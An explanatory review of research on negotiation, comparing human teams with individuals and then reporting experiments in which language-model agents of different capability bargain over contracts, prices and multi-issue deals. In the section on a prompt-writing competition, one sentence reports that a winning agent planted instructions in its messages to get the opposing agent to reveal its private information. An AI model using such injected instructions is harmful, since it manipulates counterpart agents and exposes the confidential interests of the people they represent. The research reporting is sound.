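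Hüffmeier, Zerres and colleagues (2019), in *Strong or Weak Synergy*, made this comparison in three negotiations and found that teams' advantage came from one person asking questions about interests. They calculated that strong synergy was up to four times less likely than its absence. If those are the only two possibilities, strong synergy has about a one in five chance in the most lopsided comparison, which is evidence against it but far from enough to rule it out.

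The result is compatible with the earlier finding about teams. Thompson and colleagues showed that negotiations with a team on one side produce better joint outcomes than negotiations between two individuals, and Hüffmeier and colleagues showed that the best of several individuals does about as well as a team. Since nobody knows beforehand which of three colleagues will ask the right question, sending all three avoids the risk of choosing the wrong one. However, this takes three people's time, and in most of the analyses by Hüffmeier and colleagues, individuals got much the same economic result as teams and left with a better relationship with the other side.

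The study also raises a problem for the research on ability. If one perceptive person is enough, a second able negotiator should add less than the first, who may already have found the good trades. Steinel and colleagues relied on this idea when they gave each pair the accuracy score of its more accurate member. In Barry and Friedman's mall negotiation, however, the second high scorer seemed to add more than the first. If that was more than chance, it may be because drafting a clause that suits both sides takes two capable people, while asking a question takes only one.

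Nearly all of the pairs who read the three tips before their only negotiation exchanged some information, but they scored little better than pairs who went into a first negotiation without the tips. People who ask about interests unprompted may ask better questions than people who were told to ask, or make better use of the answers. If so, asking may be a sign of skill as well as a cause of better deals, and a firm that only told its negotiators to ask would benefit less than Hüffmeier and colleagues' result suggests.

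### Why groups compete more

Teams do worse in another kind of experiment. In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues reviewed 130 comparisons between groups and individuals in situations where the parties' interests partly conflict, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Groups generally dealt with each other more competitively than individuals did. They attribute the difference to greater fear and greed between groups.

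Both motives appear in the payoff table for the prisoner's dilemma given earlier. A greedy party defects to gain 2 extra points against a cooperator, while a fearful party defects because it expects the other side to defect and doesn't want to end up with nothing. An experimenter can separate the motives by changing the payoffs. Raising the lone cooperator's payoff from 0 to 1 removes the fearful party's reason to defect, and lowering the lone defector's payoff from 5 to 3 removes the greedy party's.

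Teams can find more value in negotiations and still waste more in a prisoner's dilemma because adding people has different effects in each. In the delivery-and-price example, 40 points are hidden, and each additional person is another chance to find them. A prisoner's dilemma has no hidden value to find, and group discussion may just make members notice that defecting has a higher payoff whatever the other side does. Members can also justify defecting as loyalty to the group, which someone acting alone can't do.

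Binding contracts matter too, because a buyer who distrusts the seller can still sign the logrolling deal if the contract obliges the seller to deliver. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a party that cooperates has no such protection, so distrust leads to defection. The review chapter *When are teams an asset in negotiation* describes teams as better than individuals at solving problems but more self-interested, less trusting and less trusted. It concludes that teams have the advantage when there are several issues to settle and information that not everyone shares.

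Distrust can still waste value if it leads people to walk out. In the example where 30% of people ask the right question, a team of three and an individual together average about 150 points, compared with 140 for two individuals, as long as everyone settles. If an impasse is worth nothing and the individuals always agree, the team's advantage disappears once about one in fifteen of its negotiations fails.

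Many real agreements involve both kinds of problem. Two firms negotiating a joint research project first have to work out who contributes what, and a team on either side should help them find a better division. Then, for three years, each firm has to decide whether to send its best engineers or keep them, and the firms may not be able to specify in the contract who counts as the best. If they behave like the groups that Wildschut and colleagues reviewed, they could sign a better agreement than two individuals would but get less out of it.

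## Whether more capable language models reach better deals

The experiments on people leave the effect of ability uncertain, partly because the samples are small and most participants are students with similar test scores. With language models, researchers can avoid some of these problems. They can run the same negotiation hundreds of times, set exactly what each deal is worth to each side, and swap in a stronger model without changing the task.

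### A supply contract with one secret

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over a supply contract. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit and the buyer resells it for $60, with unsold units worth nothing. The buyer and seller have to agree on the order size and the total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

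The order size determines how much surplus the contract creates, and the payment only divides it. An extra unit costs $30 and brings in $60 if it sells, so it is worth making if it has at least an even chance of selling. The best order is therefore 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. If demand follows a bell curve with the spread that Liang and Xu chose, these orders create a surplus of about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low. An order of 60 units, halfway between, would create about $1,795 when demand is high and $595 when it is low.

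Liang and Xu compared the models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which each side also draws the right conclusions from the other's offers. When the buyer moves first in this equilibrium, the size of its order reveals its demand, and the seller accepts. When the seller moves first, a high-demand buyer accepts its offer and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer. Players in this equilibrium settle after 1.25 rounds on average and lose almost none of the surplus.

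The seller can always make the goods for less than the buyer can sell them for, so the hidden demand doesn't have to cause any waste here, unlike the hidden values in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. Almost all the surplus the models miss comes from their own mistakes, which intelligence should reduce.

In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated 240 times against copies of themselves.

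| Tier | Models | Reached agreement | Share of best possible surplus | Average rounds | Contracts that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 100.0% | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B | 99.9% | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

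More capable tiers captured more of the surplus, but two models account for nearly all of the baseline tier's shortfall. GPT-4o-mini captured 84.6% of the surplus and Qwen2.5-14B captured 89.8%. The other baseline model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, captured 98.7%, the same as Qwen3-Max and slightly more than GPT-5.2. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B were the only two of the nine that were not reasoning models, and they were also the oldest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of age. Most of the other models were so close to 100% that a stronger one had little room to improve.

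Model tier is also a weak predictor of how efficient any single negotiation will be. All the experimental conditions together explained only 7% of the variation in efficiency, and tier accounted for about two thirds of that.

The loss-making contracts are a more basic failure, because Liang and Xu had instructed the models to refuse any deal that would lose them money. GPT-4o-mini's negotiations ended in such a contract 36.2% of the time, Qwen2.5-14B's 20.0% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's 2.9%. In 109 of the 138 loss-making contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods.

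A contract can lose money for one side and still be efficient. If a low-demand buyer pays $2,300 for 40 units that will bring in about $2,160, it loses $140 and the seller makes $1,100, so their combined profit is still the full $960 available. Loss-making contracts therefore caused only 12% of the lost surplus in the experiment, while failed negotiations caused 24% and poorly chosen terms in otherwise sound contracts caused 63%. A firm would still be reckless to let GPT-4o-mini sign contracts unchecked, but the risk is mostly to the firm's own profit rather than to the joint total.

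### What the extra rounds cost

The flagship models took half a round longer than the baseline models, and all the tiers took more than twice as long as the equilibrium. One reason was that sellers that moved first proposed 60.5 units on average, which is the wrong quantity for both kinds of buyer, so the pair had to bargain toward a better one. Liang and Xu think the stronger models search more for a better quantity, while the weaker ones settle for an early offer.

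To price the delay, they gave each side a discount factor, the fraction of a deal's value that the side keeps with each further round. In some negotiations both sides kept 0.9. In others the buyer kept 0.7 or 0.4 while the seller kept 0.9, or the seller kept 0.4 and the buyer 0.9. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that every pair splits the surplus evenly and settles after its tier's average number of rounds. The share of the best possible surplus that survives is then:

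| Kept per round by buyer / seller | Flagship | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.9 | 78.0% | 75.7% |
| 0.7 / 0.9 | 61.2% | 62.2% |
| 0.4 / 0.9 | 45.3% | 47.0% |

Flagship models reach better contracts, but these make up for the extra bargaining time only when both sides are patient. Averaged over all the discount factors in the experiment, flagship models kept 65.3% of the surplus, baseline models 65.4% and mid-tier models 68.0%, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a baseline model, kept the most at 79.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 76.9%. Qwen3-Max, which took 3.75 rounds on average, came last at 50.8%.

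How much this matters depends on how much value a deal loses per round in practice. Two models can exchange offers in seconds, and hardly any contract loses a tenth of its value in that time, so Liang and Xu describe the discounted figures as a stress test. The loss would be real if a manager had to approve each offer before it went out.

More capable models don't necessarily take longer to reach a deal. When Liang and Xu let GPT-5.2 reason at greater length before each offer, it settled in fewer rounds and so lost less to discounting. Neither the undiscounted surplus nor its division between the two sides changed detectably.

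### Who gets the larger share

The company that made a model was a better predictor of how buyer and seller split the surplus than the model's tier. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Qwen3-Max buyers took 91% from Qwen3-Max sellers, while GPT-5.2 buyers took 38% from GPT-5.2 sellers, although both pairs created almost the same total surplus.

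Liang and Xu then had the three flagship models negotiate with each other. Gemini-3-Pro, which had split the surplus roughly evenly when negotiating with itself, got 67% of it as a buyer and 48% as a seller against the other two. GPT-5.2 got 55% as a buyer and 43% as a seller. Qwen3-Max got only 27% as a seller, and 21% when Gemini-3-Pro was the buyer. Its weakness as a seller also reduced the total surplus. Contracts captured 91.9% of the possible surplus when Qwen3-Max sold to GPT-5.2 and 94.0% when it sold to Gemini-3-Pro, compared with over 98% when either of them sold to Qwen3-Max.

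Among models from one company, the stronger one took more of the surplus. GPT-5.2 kept about 65% when it sold to GPT-5-mini, and GPT-5-mini kept about 48% when it sold to GPT-5.2. The stronger seller earned $931 a contract and the weaker one $680, partly because GPT-5.2 held out almost half a round longer. But these mixed pairs captured 96.8% of the possible surplus, and pairs of identical models captured 96.1%, a difference that could be chance. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.2 on one side therefore changed the split of the surplus much more than its size.

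The discount factors set in the prompt, which both sides knew, affected the division more than the model's maker or tier did. They accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share in the self-play negotiations, and tier accounted for 8%. A buyer with a high discount factor loses little by waiting, so an impatient seller has to offer it more.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the stronger of two Claude models also got better prices, this time for real goods. Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees in an office marketplace, after Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade and at what price. Nobody could intervene once trading began. Anthropic ran four copies of the market and carried out the trades from only one. In two copies, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a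 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. Haiku sold one employee's broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. People didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06.

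Every dollar that Opus gained on price came from the other side, so these results don't measure waste. Anthropic mentions that an earlier study of model size by Zhu, Sun and colleagues reached similar conclusions. Stanford HAI's article on that study, *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), suggests that people may need to bring the "best" agent to the table. That is sensible advice for one party, but if both follow it, the price could end up where it started.

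### Reaching a deal at all

When price is the only issue, efficiency depends mostly on trading when a deal is worthwhile. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) tests this with five models and a catalogue of goods from Craigslist and Amazon. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, in a total of 15,000 negotiations. Each side knew its own limit, the most it would pay or the least it would accept, but not the other side's.

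Each pair negotiated over 600 items. For 400 of them, the buyer's limit was above the seller's, so a deal could benefit both. The table shows how often the models reached a deal on these and what share of the surplus they took when they did.

| Model | Agreement rate as buyer | Agreement rate as seller | Share of surplus as buyer | Share of surplus as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 95.6% | 47.2% | 77.0% |
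| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 96.7% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 94% | about 92% | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.4% | 94.9% | 24.3% | 57.6% |

(The agreement rates for DeepSeek-V3 come from dividing its overall score by its share of the surplus.)

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took the largest share as both buyer and seller and also closed the most deals, so its hard bargaining did not lead to fewer agreements. As a seller, it opened at about three times its own limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then conceded faster than any of them. As a buyer, Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded fastest, took the smallest share and failed to reach a deal most often. Opening high doesn't prove skill by itself, though. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four language models with human negotiators and found that the models opened at the extremes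 of the possible range however strong their position was, while the people adapted to the situation.

The models differed much less in how often they reached agreement than in the shares they won. Four of the five closed about 94% to 98% of possible deals as buyers, and all five closed about 92% to 96% as sellers. Gemini-2.5-Pro took the second-largest share in both roles but had the lowest agreement rate of any seller. Even perfect bargainers would be expected to miss some deals, because the ranges of possible buyer and seller limits overlapped and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies.

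For the other 200 items, the seller's limit was above the buyer's, so the efficient result was no deal. Suppose a seller who needs at least $50 sells an item for $38 to a buyer who values it at $40. The buyer gains $2 and the seller loses $12, so the sale destroys $10 of value. The models rarely made such deals, except when o3 was the buyer. Sellers accepted a loss 5.0% of the time against o3, compared with 0.4% against the next most persuasive buyer. GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3 and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 9.5%, but o3 never did when selling to another copy of itself. The gap in ability between the two models caused this waste, and a weaker buyer would have destroyed less value.

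Instructions can also affect how often models agree. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues held a competition in which people from around the world wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents negotiated a rental contract, a job contract and the price of a chair. Each contract had several issues on which the parties could trade concessions. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the competition compared prompts rather than models. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an article for MIT's business school, reports a final total of over 180,000 negotiations.

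In an earlier analysis of about 120,000 of these negotiations, Vaccaro and colleagues used GPT-4.5 to score each prompt for how much it emphasized warmth (friendliness and an understanding of the other side's needs). In the rental and job negotiations, agents with warmer prompts earned more points and created more joint value. Both gains came entirely from reaching agreement more often. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmth had no detectable effect on joint value, and warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones.

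A later version of *Advancing AI Negotiations* links asking questions and expressing gratitude to reaching deals, and long conversations to impasse. Aggressive agents got good terms when they settled but, as Walsh reports, were more likely to end in deadlock. o3 nevertheless succeeded with high opening offers, possibly because it conceded enough afterwards to close the deal, whereas a weaker model told to be ruthless may refuse to move. The warm prompts may also have helped because GPT-4o-mini so often fails to agree. The three flagship models in Liang and Xu's experiment reached agreement every time, so a friendlier prompt had no impasses to prevent.

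The prompt that won the competition overall made its agent reason through its goals, possible concessions and the other side's priorities before making offers. Reasoning models learn to do something similar in training, so the win is mild evidence that capability helps, although one winning prompt among hundreds is not a controlled test. One of the agents that claimed the most value for itself put instructions in its messages to try to make the other agent reveal its private information.

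In Project Deal, by contrast, employees who asked for aggressive bargaining did not sell significantly more or pay significantly less. Nor did they get significantly better prices when selling, once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. But they gave their instructions in interviews of less than ten minutes, whereas the contestants had several days to test their prompts against other agents and rewrite them.

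People made about two more trades when Opus, the stronger model, represented them than when Haiku did. If each trade left both sides better off, this would be a gain in efficiency that, unlike the price effects, wouldn't have to come at someone else's expense. But some of these trades may have displaced others, since an Opus agent that buys a lamp first prevents a Haiku agent from buying it. The four markets produced 782 trades in total. The real market, in which Opus represented everyone, had 186, while the other three averaged 199 even though two of them included Haiku. These totals show no sign that a market made up entirely of the stronger model trades more.

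Anthropic reports the prices and numbers of deals in Project Deal, but not how much each item was worth to the people who traded it, so the results don't show whether joint gains rose. More trades don't necessarily mean more value. For example, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

### Training a model to bargain

Comparing finished models mixes general capability with other differences in how they were made. Training several sizes of one model family to negotiate gives a cleaner comparison and also shows where the extra points come from.

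Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers, from 2.3 billion to 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned more reward. The reward was the seller's own result, with a penalty for failing to agree. Each contract had 7 to 10 issues, including some where the parties' interests were directly opposed, such as price, and others where they could gain by trading concessions.

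The sellers were trained against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Tabacof and Joglekar then tested them against two buyers that had not been used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, and compared each trained seller with the untrained model of the same size. They scored each side's result from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best. The table covers the scenarios in which both the trained and untrained sellers reached a deal. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model, and the higher rate was three times the lower.

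| Size and learning rate | Seller's gain on opposed issues | Seller's gain on tradeable issues | Change for buyer | Change in joint total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion, lower | +0.010 | +0.015 | −0.013 | +0.011 |
| 2.3 billion, higher | +0.015 | +0.019 | −0.011 | +0.023 |
| 4.5 billion, lower | +0.006 | +0.018 | 0.000 | +0.024 |
| 4.5 billion, higher | +0.037 | +0.051 | −0.055 | +0.033 |
| 12 billion, lower | +0.049 | +0.016 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
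| 12 billion, higher | +0.062 | +0.015 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31 billion, lower | +0.062 | +0.016 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 31 billion, higher | +0.065 | +0.015 | −0.039 | +0.042 |

At the two larger model sizes, 75% to 81% of the seller's gain came from the opposed issues. At the lower learning rate, the 31-billion-parameter model gained 0.078 as seller and the buyer lost 0.072, so the joint total barely changed. At the higher rate, the same model gained 0.080 while the buyer lost only 0.039, and the joint total rose by 0.042. That increase is real but small, given that each side's result can range from 0 to 1.

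The larger models were better at learning to win on price but no better at learning to logroll. Gains on the tradeable issues hardly depended on model size, and were between 0.015 and 0.019 in every case except the 4.5-billion model at the higher rate.

The difference in joint totals can't be attributed to the learning rate alone, because the lower-rate sellers trained for 104 steps and the higher-rate ones for only 56. Tabacof and Joglekar also trained each version only once and chose these measures after seeing the results. They did not check whether the contracts were Pareto-efficient.

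They also trained a 2.3-billion-parameter model at ten times the lower rate. Its score rose by 0.105 and the buyer's fell by the same amount, so their combined score did not change. A leaderboard that ranks negotiators by their own scores would count this as progress. Those scores also don't follow general capability very closely. The untrained 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored 0.525 as a seller, about the same as the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5 (0.515) and GPT-5.6-Terra (0.504), although larger untrained Gemma models did score higher than smaller ones.

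Bergemann and colleagues found an even sharper conflict between a seller's share and the joint total when they trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, to bargain over a single price. They first trained the models to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and then used reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. The table shows how often the 14-billion-parameter model reached agreement as a seller when a deal was possible, against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which it had not trained against.

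| Stage of training | Against GPT-4.1 | Against o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| After imitation | 49.3% | 41.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 95.5% |

In most cases, imitation roughly doubled the share of the surplus that the Qwen3 models took from each deal, because they learned to hold out for good terms. But as a seller, the 14-billion-parameter model walked away from more than half the deals that would have benefited both sides. Reinforcement learning restored the agreements, but the model's share against GPT-4.1 fell to 40.2%, close to the 39.4% it had taken before any training. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter model as a buyer, which reached only 53.5% of possible deals with GPT-4.1 before training and 69.8% after imitation, perhaps because it first had to learn to negotiate coherently.

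Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward for the swing back towards closing deals. A model got no reward for accepting a loss and none for walking away, even when that was right, so it had no reason to prefer refusing a bad deal. When no deal could benefit both sides, the 8-billion-parameter seller accepted a loss against o3-mini 4.0% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The 14-billion-parameter seller never did so more than 0.25% of the time.

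Neither team rewarded a model for the other side's outcome. A seller trained this way has reason to find a trade that helps both parties only if it can keep some of the gain, and a larger model is just as free to get its reward by raising the price.

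## Why language-model negotiators still miss joint gains

In the supply negotiations that Liang and Xu ran, language models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the maximum possible surplus. With more issues to settle, models agree almost as often, but their contracts can be much worse. You can't tell this from the transcripts, because both sides are polite, make concessions and sign. A company that judged its negotiating agents by how many deals they closed would miss the problem.

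### Deals hardly better than a random pick

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, ran 160 negotiations between language models over job offers and supplier contracts. Each negotiation covered five issues with five options apiece, giving 3,125 possible contracts. The parties could trade concessions on two issues, had opposed interests on one and wanted the same option on another. The fifth mattered little to either. Each agent saw only its own points table, but the researchers had both and could work out which contracts were Pareto-optimal.

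The agents agreed in 96.2% of the negotiations, after about six turns on average. Only one of the 154 agreements (0.7%) was Pareto-optimal, and the average agreement lost 20.5% of the available joint value. In 76.6% of the agreements, the pair missed the best option on the issue where they wanted the same thing, so changing that one term would have made both sides better off. About 36 pairs got that issue right, but all except one of them missed joint gains on other issues. Thompson and Hastie found that people also overlook shared interests.

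Li and colleagues compared each deal with the average of all contracts that both sides would have accepted in the same scenario, which is what a pair could expect from drawing an acceptable contract at random.

| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable contract | Average difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% | −3.7 points (−5.1 to −2.4) |
| Pareto-optimal | 0.7% | 1.1% | −0.4 points (−1.1 to 0.9) |
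| Best option on the shared-interest issue | 23.4% | 24.8% | −1.5 points (−8.0 to 5.6) |

Negotiating recovered only about 15% of the value that a random pick would have wasted, and made no detectable difference on the other two measures. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, because the random pick was made only from contracts both sides would accept, while the agents had to avoid unacceptable contracts without knowing the other side's limit. Even so, six turns of conversation should be enough to discover a shared interest.

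Deception doesn't explain much of the loss. Li and colleagues told half the pairs to describe their priorities truthfully and allowed the other half to misrepresent them. The honest pairs lost 19.5% of the joint value and the others lost 21.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Knowing what the other side wants, and using it

To logroll, a negotiator has to infer the other side's priorities, plan a trade, propose it, and hold out for what it asked for in return. Models could fail at any of these steps.

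Li and colleagues gave a model the finished transcript and one side's points, and asked what the other side wanted. It named the other side's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, but identified the issue on which both sides' interests matched only 36.9% of the time. Its estimates of the lowest score the other side would accept were off by about 23 points out of 100.

Language models miss joint gains partly because they assume others share their priorities. The researchers gave the same transcript to a model playing an outside reader and changed only the points assigned to that reader. The model identified a party's top priority 66.6% of the time when its own points matched that party's priorities, and 51.6% when they were opposed to them. This error hides trades, because a buyer who cares most about delivery, and thinks the seller does too, won't expect the seller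 to give way on delivery in return for a better price.

Pairs that made more accurate inferences about each other reached only slightly better contracts, though. The more accurate half lost 20.0% of the joint value, and the other half lost 21.3%.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, removed most of the need for agents to infer what the other side wanted by telling them. Copies of Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, warranty and interior. The researchers put a ranked list of the other side's priorities, with advice never to give anything away for free, in the prompt of the buyer, the seller, both or neither. They ran 100 negotiations for each condition and scored each side's result from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best. The last column below is calculated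 from the others, counting an impasse as 0.

| Who received the list | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Total, signed deals | No deal | Total, all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% | 0.95 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% | 0.97 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% | 0.87 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% | 0.99 |

According to their logged reasoning, agents with the list identified the other side's main priorities early, and their accuracy was above about 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation. This is less impressive because they had been given the answer, but agents without the list also did better than chance.

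Sellers who had a list of the buyer's preferences ended up worse off than sellers who didn't. They used the list to please the buyer and asked for little in return. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the car model or interior sold for within $1,000 of what sellers who got their choice received.

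Cosentino and colleagues treat these free concessions as a strategic failure. They are one for the seller, but the pair gains whenever the seller gives up something the buyer values more, even if the seller gets nothing back. In a second experiment, telling both sides each other's priorities cut the average distance from the nearest Pareto-efficient contract from 0.084 to 0.053. Poor inference about those priorities is therefore probably one reason why the agents in *Mind or Message?* did so badly.

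The final price also followed the first price that either side named, and depended only weakly on how much the buyer or the seller cared about price. In many bargaining tasks this would affect only how the gains are split. Here, the importance of price varied between negotiations, so a high price was efficient when the seller cared about it much more than the buyer did, and a low price was efficient when the buyer cared much more. Negotiators who adjust only slightly from the opening price will miss the efficient price.

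### Stating a trade and holding out for it

Prompting agents to think in terms of exchange, rather than give things away, had no measurable effect on efficiency. Cosentino and colleagues required both agents to fill in a template before every offer, naming a term to concede, a term to demand and a package of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that". The average distance from the nearest efficient contract rose from 0.053 to 0.058 when both sides had the list of priorities, and from 0.084 to 0.095 when neither did. DeepSeek-R1 showed no clear gain either.

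Among agents with the list, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. This could be chance, since pairs with neither list nor template failed to reach a deal 13% of the time in one experiment and 5% in the other.

One exchange shows how reasonable trades can fail to combine into a better deal. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 allowance for its old car. Instead of accepting or rejecting this, the seller offered to include the accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. That cancelled what the buyer had asked for, so the buyer would no longer get anything for its larger down payment. The agents could plan and propose a trade, but they didn't pursue it long enough to get an answer.

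The instructions may also be part of the cause. Cosentino and colleagues told the agents that making a deal was important and that any deal above their limit was better than none. They set each agent's limit at its worst feasible contract, so almost any contract would be acceptable. A model that follows such instructions closely will give in early, and the experiment can't show whether an agent gave in because it was following instructions or because it couldn't bargain.

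### How stronger models do

Neither study shows whether a more capable model would do better. Li and colleagues used two model families, which they don't name, and did not compare a stronger model with a weaker one. Cosentino and colleagues repeated their experiments on a second model to check their findings, not to compare ability.

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) did compare models. Its benchmark, AgenticPay, has 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rental. In each task, the same model plays every buyer and seller. They bargain over price and over terms such as delivery speed or the length of a lease. As in the supply contract, price only divides the surplus between buyer and seller.

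| Model | Ran out of time | Average rounds | Share of best possible surplus, failures counted as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.6% | 5.7 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5% | 6.6 | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.1% | 4.5 | 41% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.7% | 3.2 | 35% |
| InternVL3-38B | 8.2% | 3.2 | 29% |

The three commercial models created more value than the two smaller open ones and bargained for longer, as the flagship models did over the supply contract. Among agreed contracts, the average share ranged from 57% for InternVL3 to 67% for Gemini. When failures count as zero, InternVL3's average falls to 29%. Timeouts are too rare to explain this drop, so presumably many of its contracts left one side worse off than no deal, an outcome Liu and colleagues also score as zero.

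Few agreements reached the efficient frontier, the set of all Pareto-optimal contracts, even though Liu and colleagues counted any contract within 0.05 of it on a scale where the best possible surplus is 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached it most often, in 21.2% of its agreements, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4. Agreements that were both efficient and fair were rarer, at 8.5% for Claude, 8.1% for GPT-5.4 and no more than 8.9% for any model. Fairness matters because a party that gets little from a deal has less reason to sign it. The fairness test was lenient, since a fully efficient deal passed as long as neither side took more than about 72% of the surplus, but more than half of Claude's efficient deals failed it.

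*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores for some models on a job offer with several issues, adapted from a business-school exercise. Each side's preferences were again private. Each model negotiated with itself 20 times, first unaided and then with software that had it track what the other side seemed to want and set goals for each round. Scores are shares of the largest possible surplus, and pairs of MBA students finishing a negotiation course averaged 87.4%.

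| Model | Unaided | With tracking and planning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Grok-3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

GPT-5's result is the best evidence here that a strong model can find most of the joint gains without seeing the other side's preferences. But it comes from one exercise, and similar ones may have been in the training data. The models' ranking also doesn't closely follow their general capability. Claude Opus 4.5 got better prices than Claude Haiku 4.5 in Project Deal, but in this exercise it created less joint value than the students and about as much as the older GPT-4.1.

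The tracking and planning software in *PieArena* added about ten points for the models that scored lowest and one for GPT-5. It may have helped where the car-sale template failed because it kept track of the other side and carried a plan from round to round, which the car-sale agents lacked. The template instead prompted a new swap at every turn. This explanation is a guess, since the tasks and models also differed.

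### Why the supply contract scores were so high

The three studies that compare models differ from each other as much as they differ from the two that don't.

| Study | Terms to settle | What an agent doesn't know | Main result | Compares models of different capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Xu | 2 | The seller doesn't know whether demand is high or low | 95.4% of best surplus | Yes, nine models |
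| Zhu and colleagues | Several | The other side's preferences | 75% to 96% for the models above | Yes, 13 models |
| Liu and colleagues | Price and several others | The other side's preferences | 57% to 67% in signed deals | Yes, five models |
| Li and colleagues | 5 | The other side's preferences | 79.5% of joint value, 0.7% Pareto-optimal | No |
| Cosentino and colleagues | 10 | The other side's preferences, unless told | 0.05 to 0.08 from the nearest efficient contract | No |

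Each additional issue gives negotiators another chance to miss the efficient option. If a pair independently finds the efficient option on each of four issues 80% of the time, it gets all four right only 41% of the time. In the supply contract, only the order size affects the total surplus, and a near miss loses little of it. When demand is high, ordering 70 units instead of 80 still captures 95% of the surplus. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) points out that much research on bargaining between models uses price haggling, which is usually purely distributive and so can't show whether models find trades that benefit both sides.

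Liang and Xu's prompts also gave both sides the formulas for each other's profits, so the buyer, which knew the demand, could calculate the best order by itself and propose it. In the five-issue contracts, neither side had enough information to find the best deal alone.

Negotiation is harder still when agents must estimate what a contract is worth. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), models negotiated a catering contract in free text and then carried it out over several weeks, with random prices, spoilage and delivery losses. The models agreed on efficient contracts when there was little randomness. In one highly random setting, only three of nine model pairings negotiated contracts that benefited both sides, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better than the models. Unless prompted, the models also left out clauses for what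 should happen if something went wrong, although such clauses could have improved the contracts.

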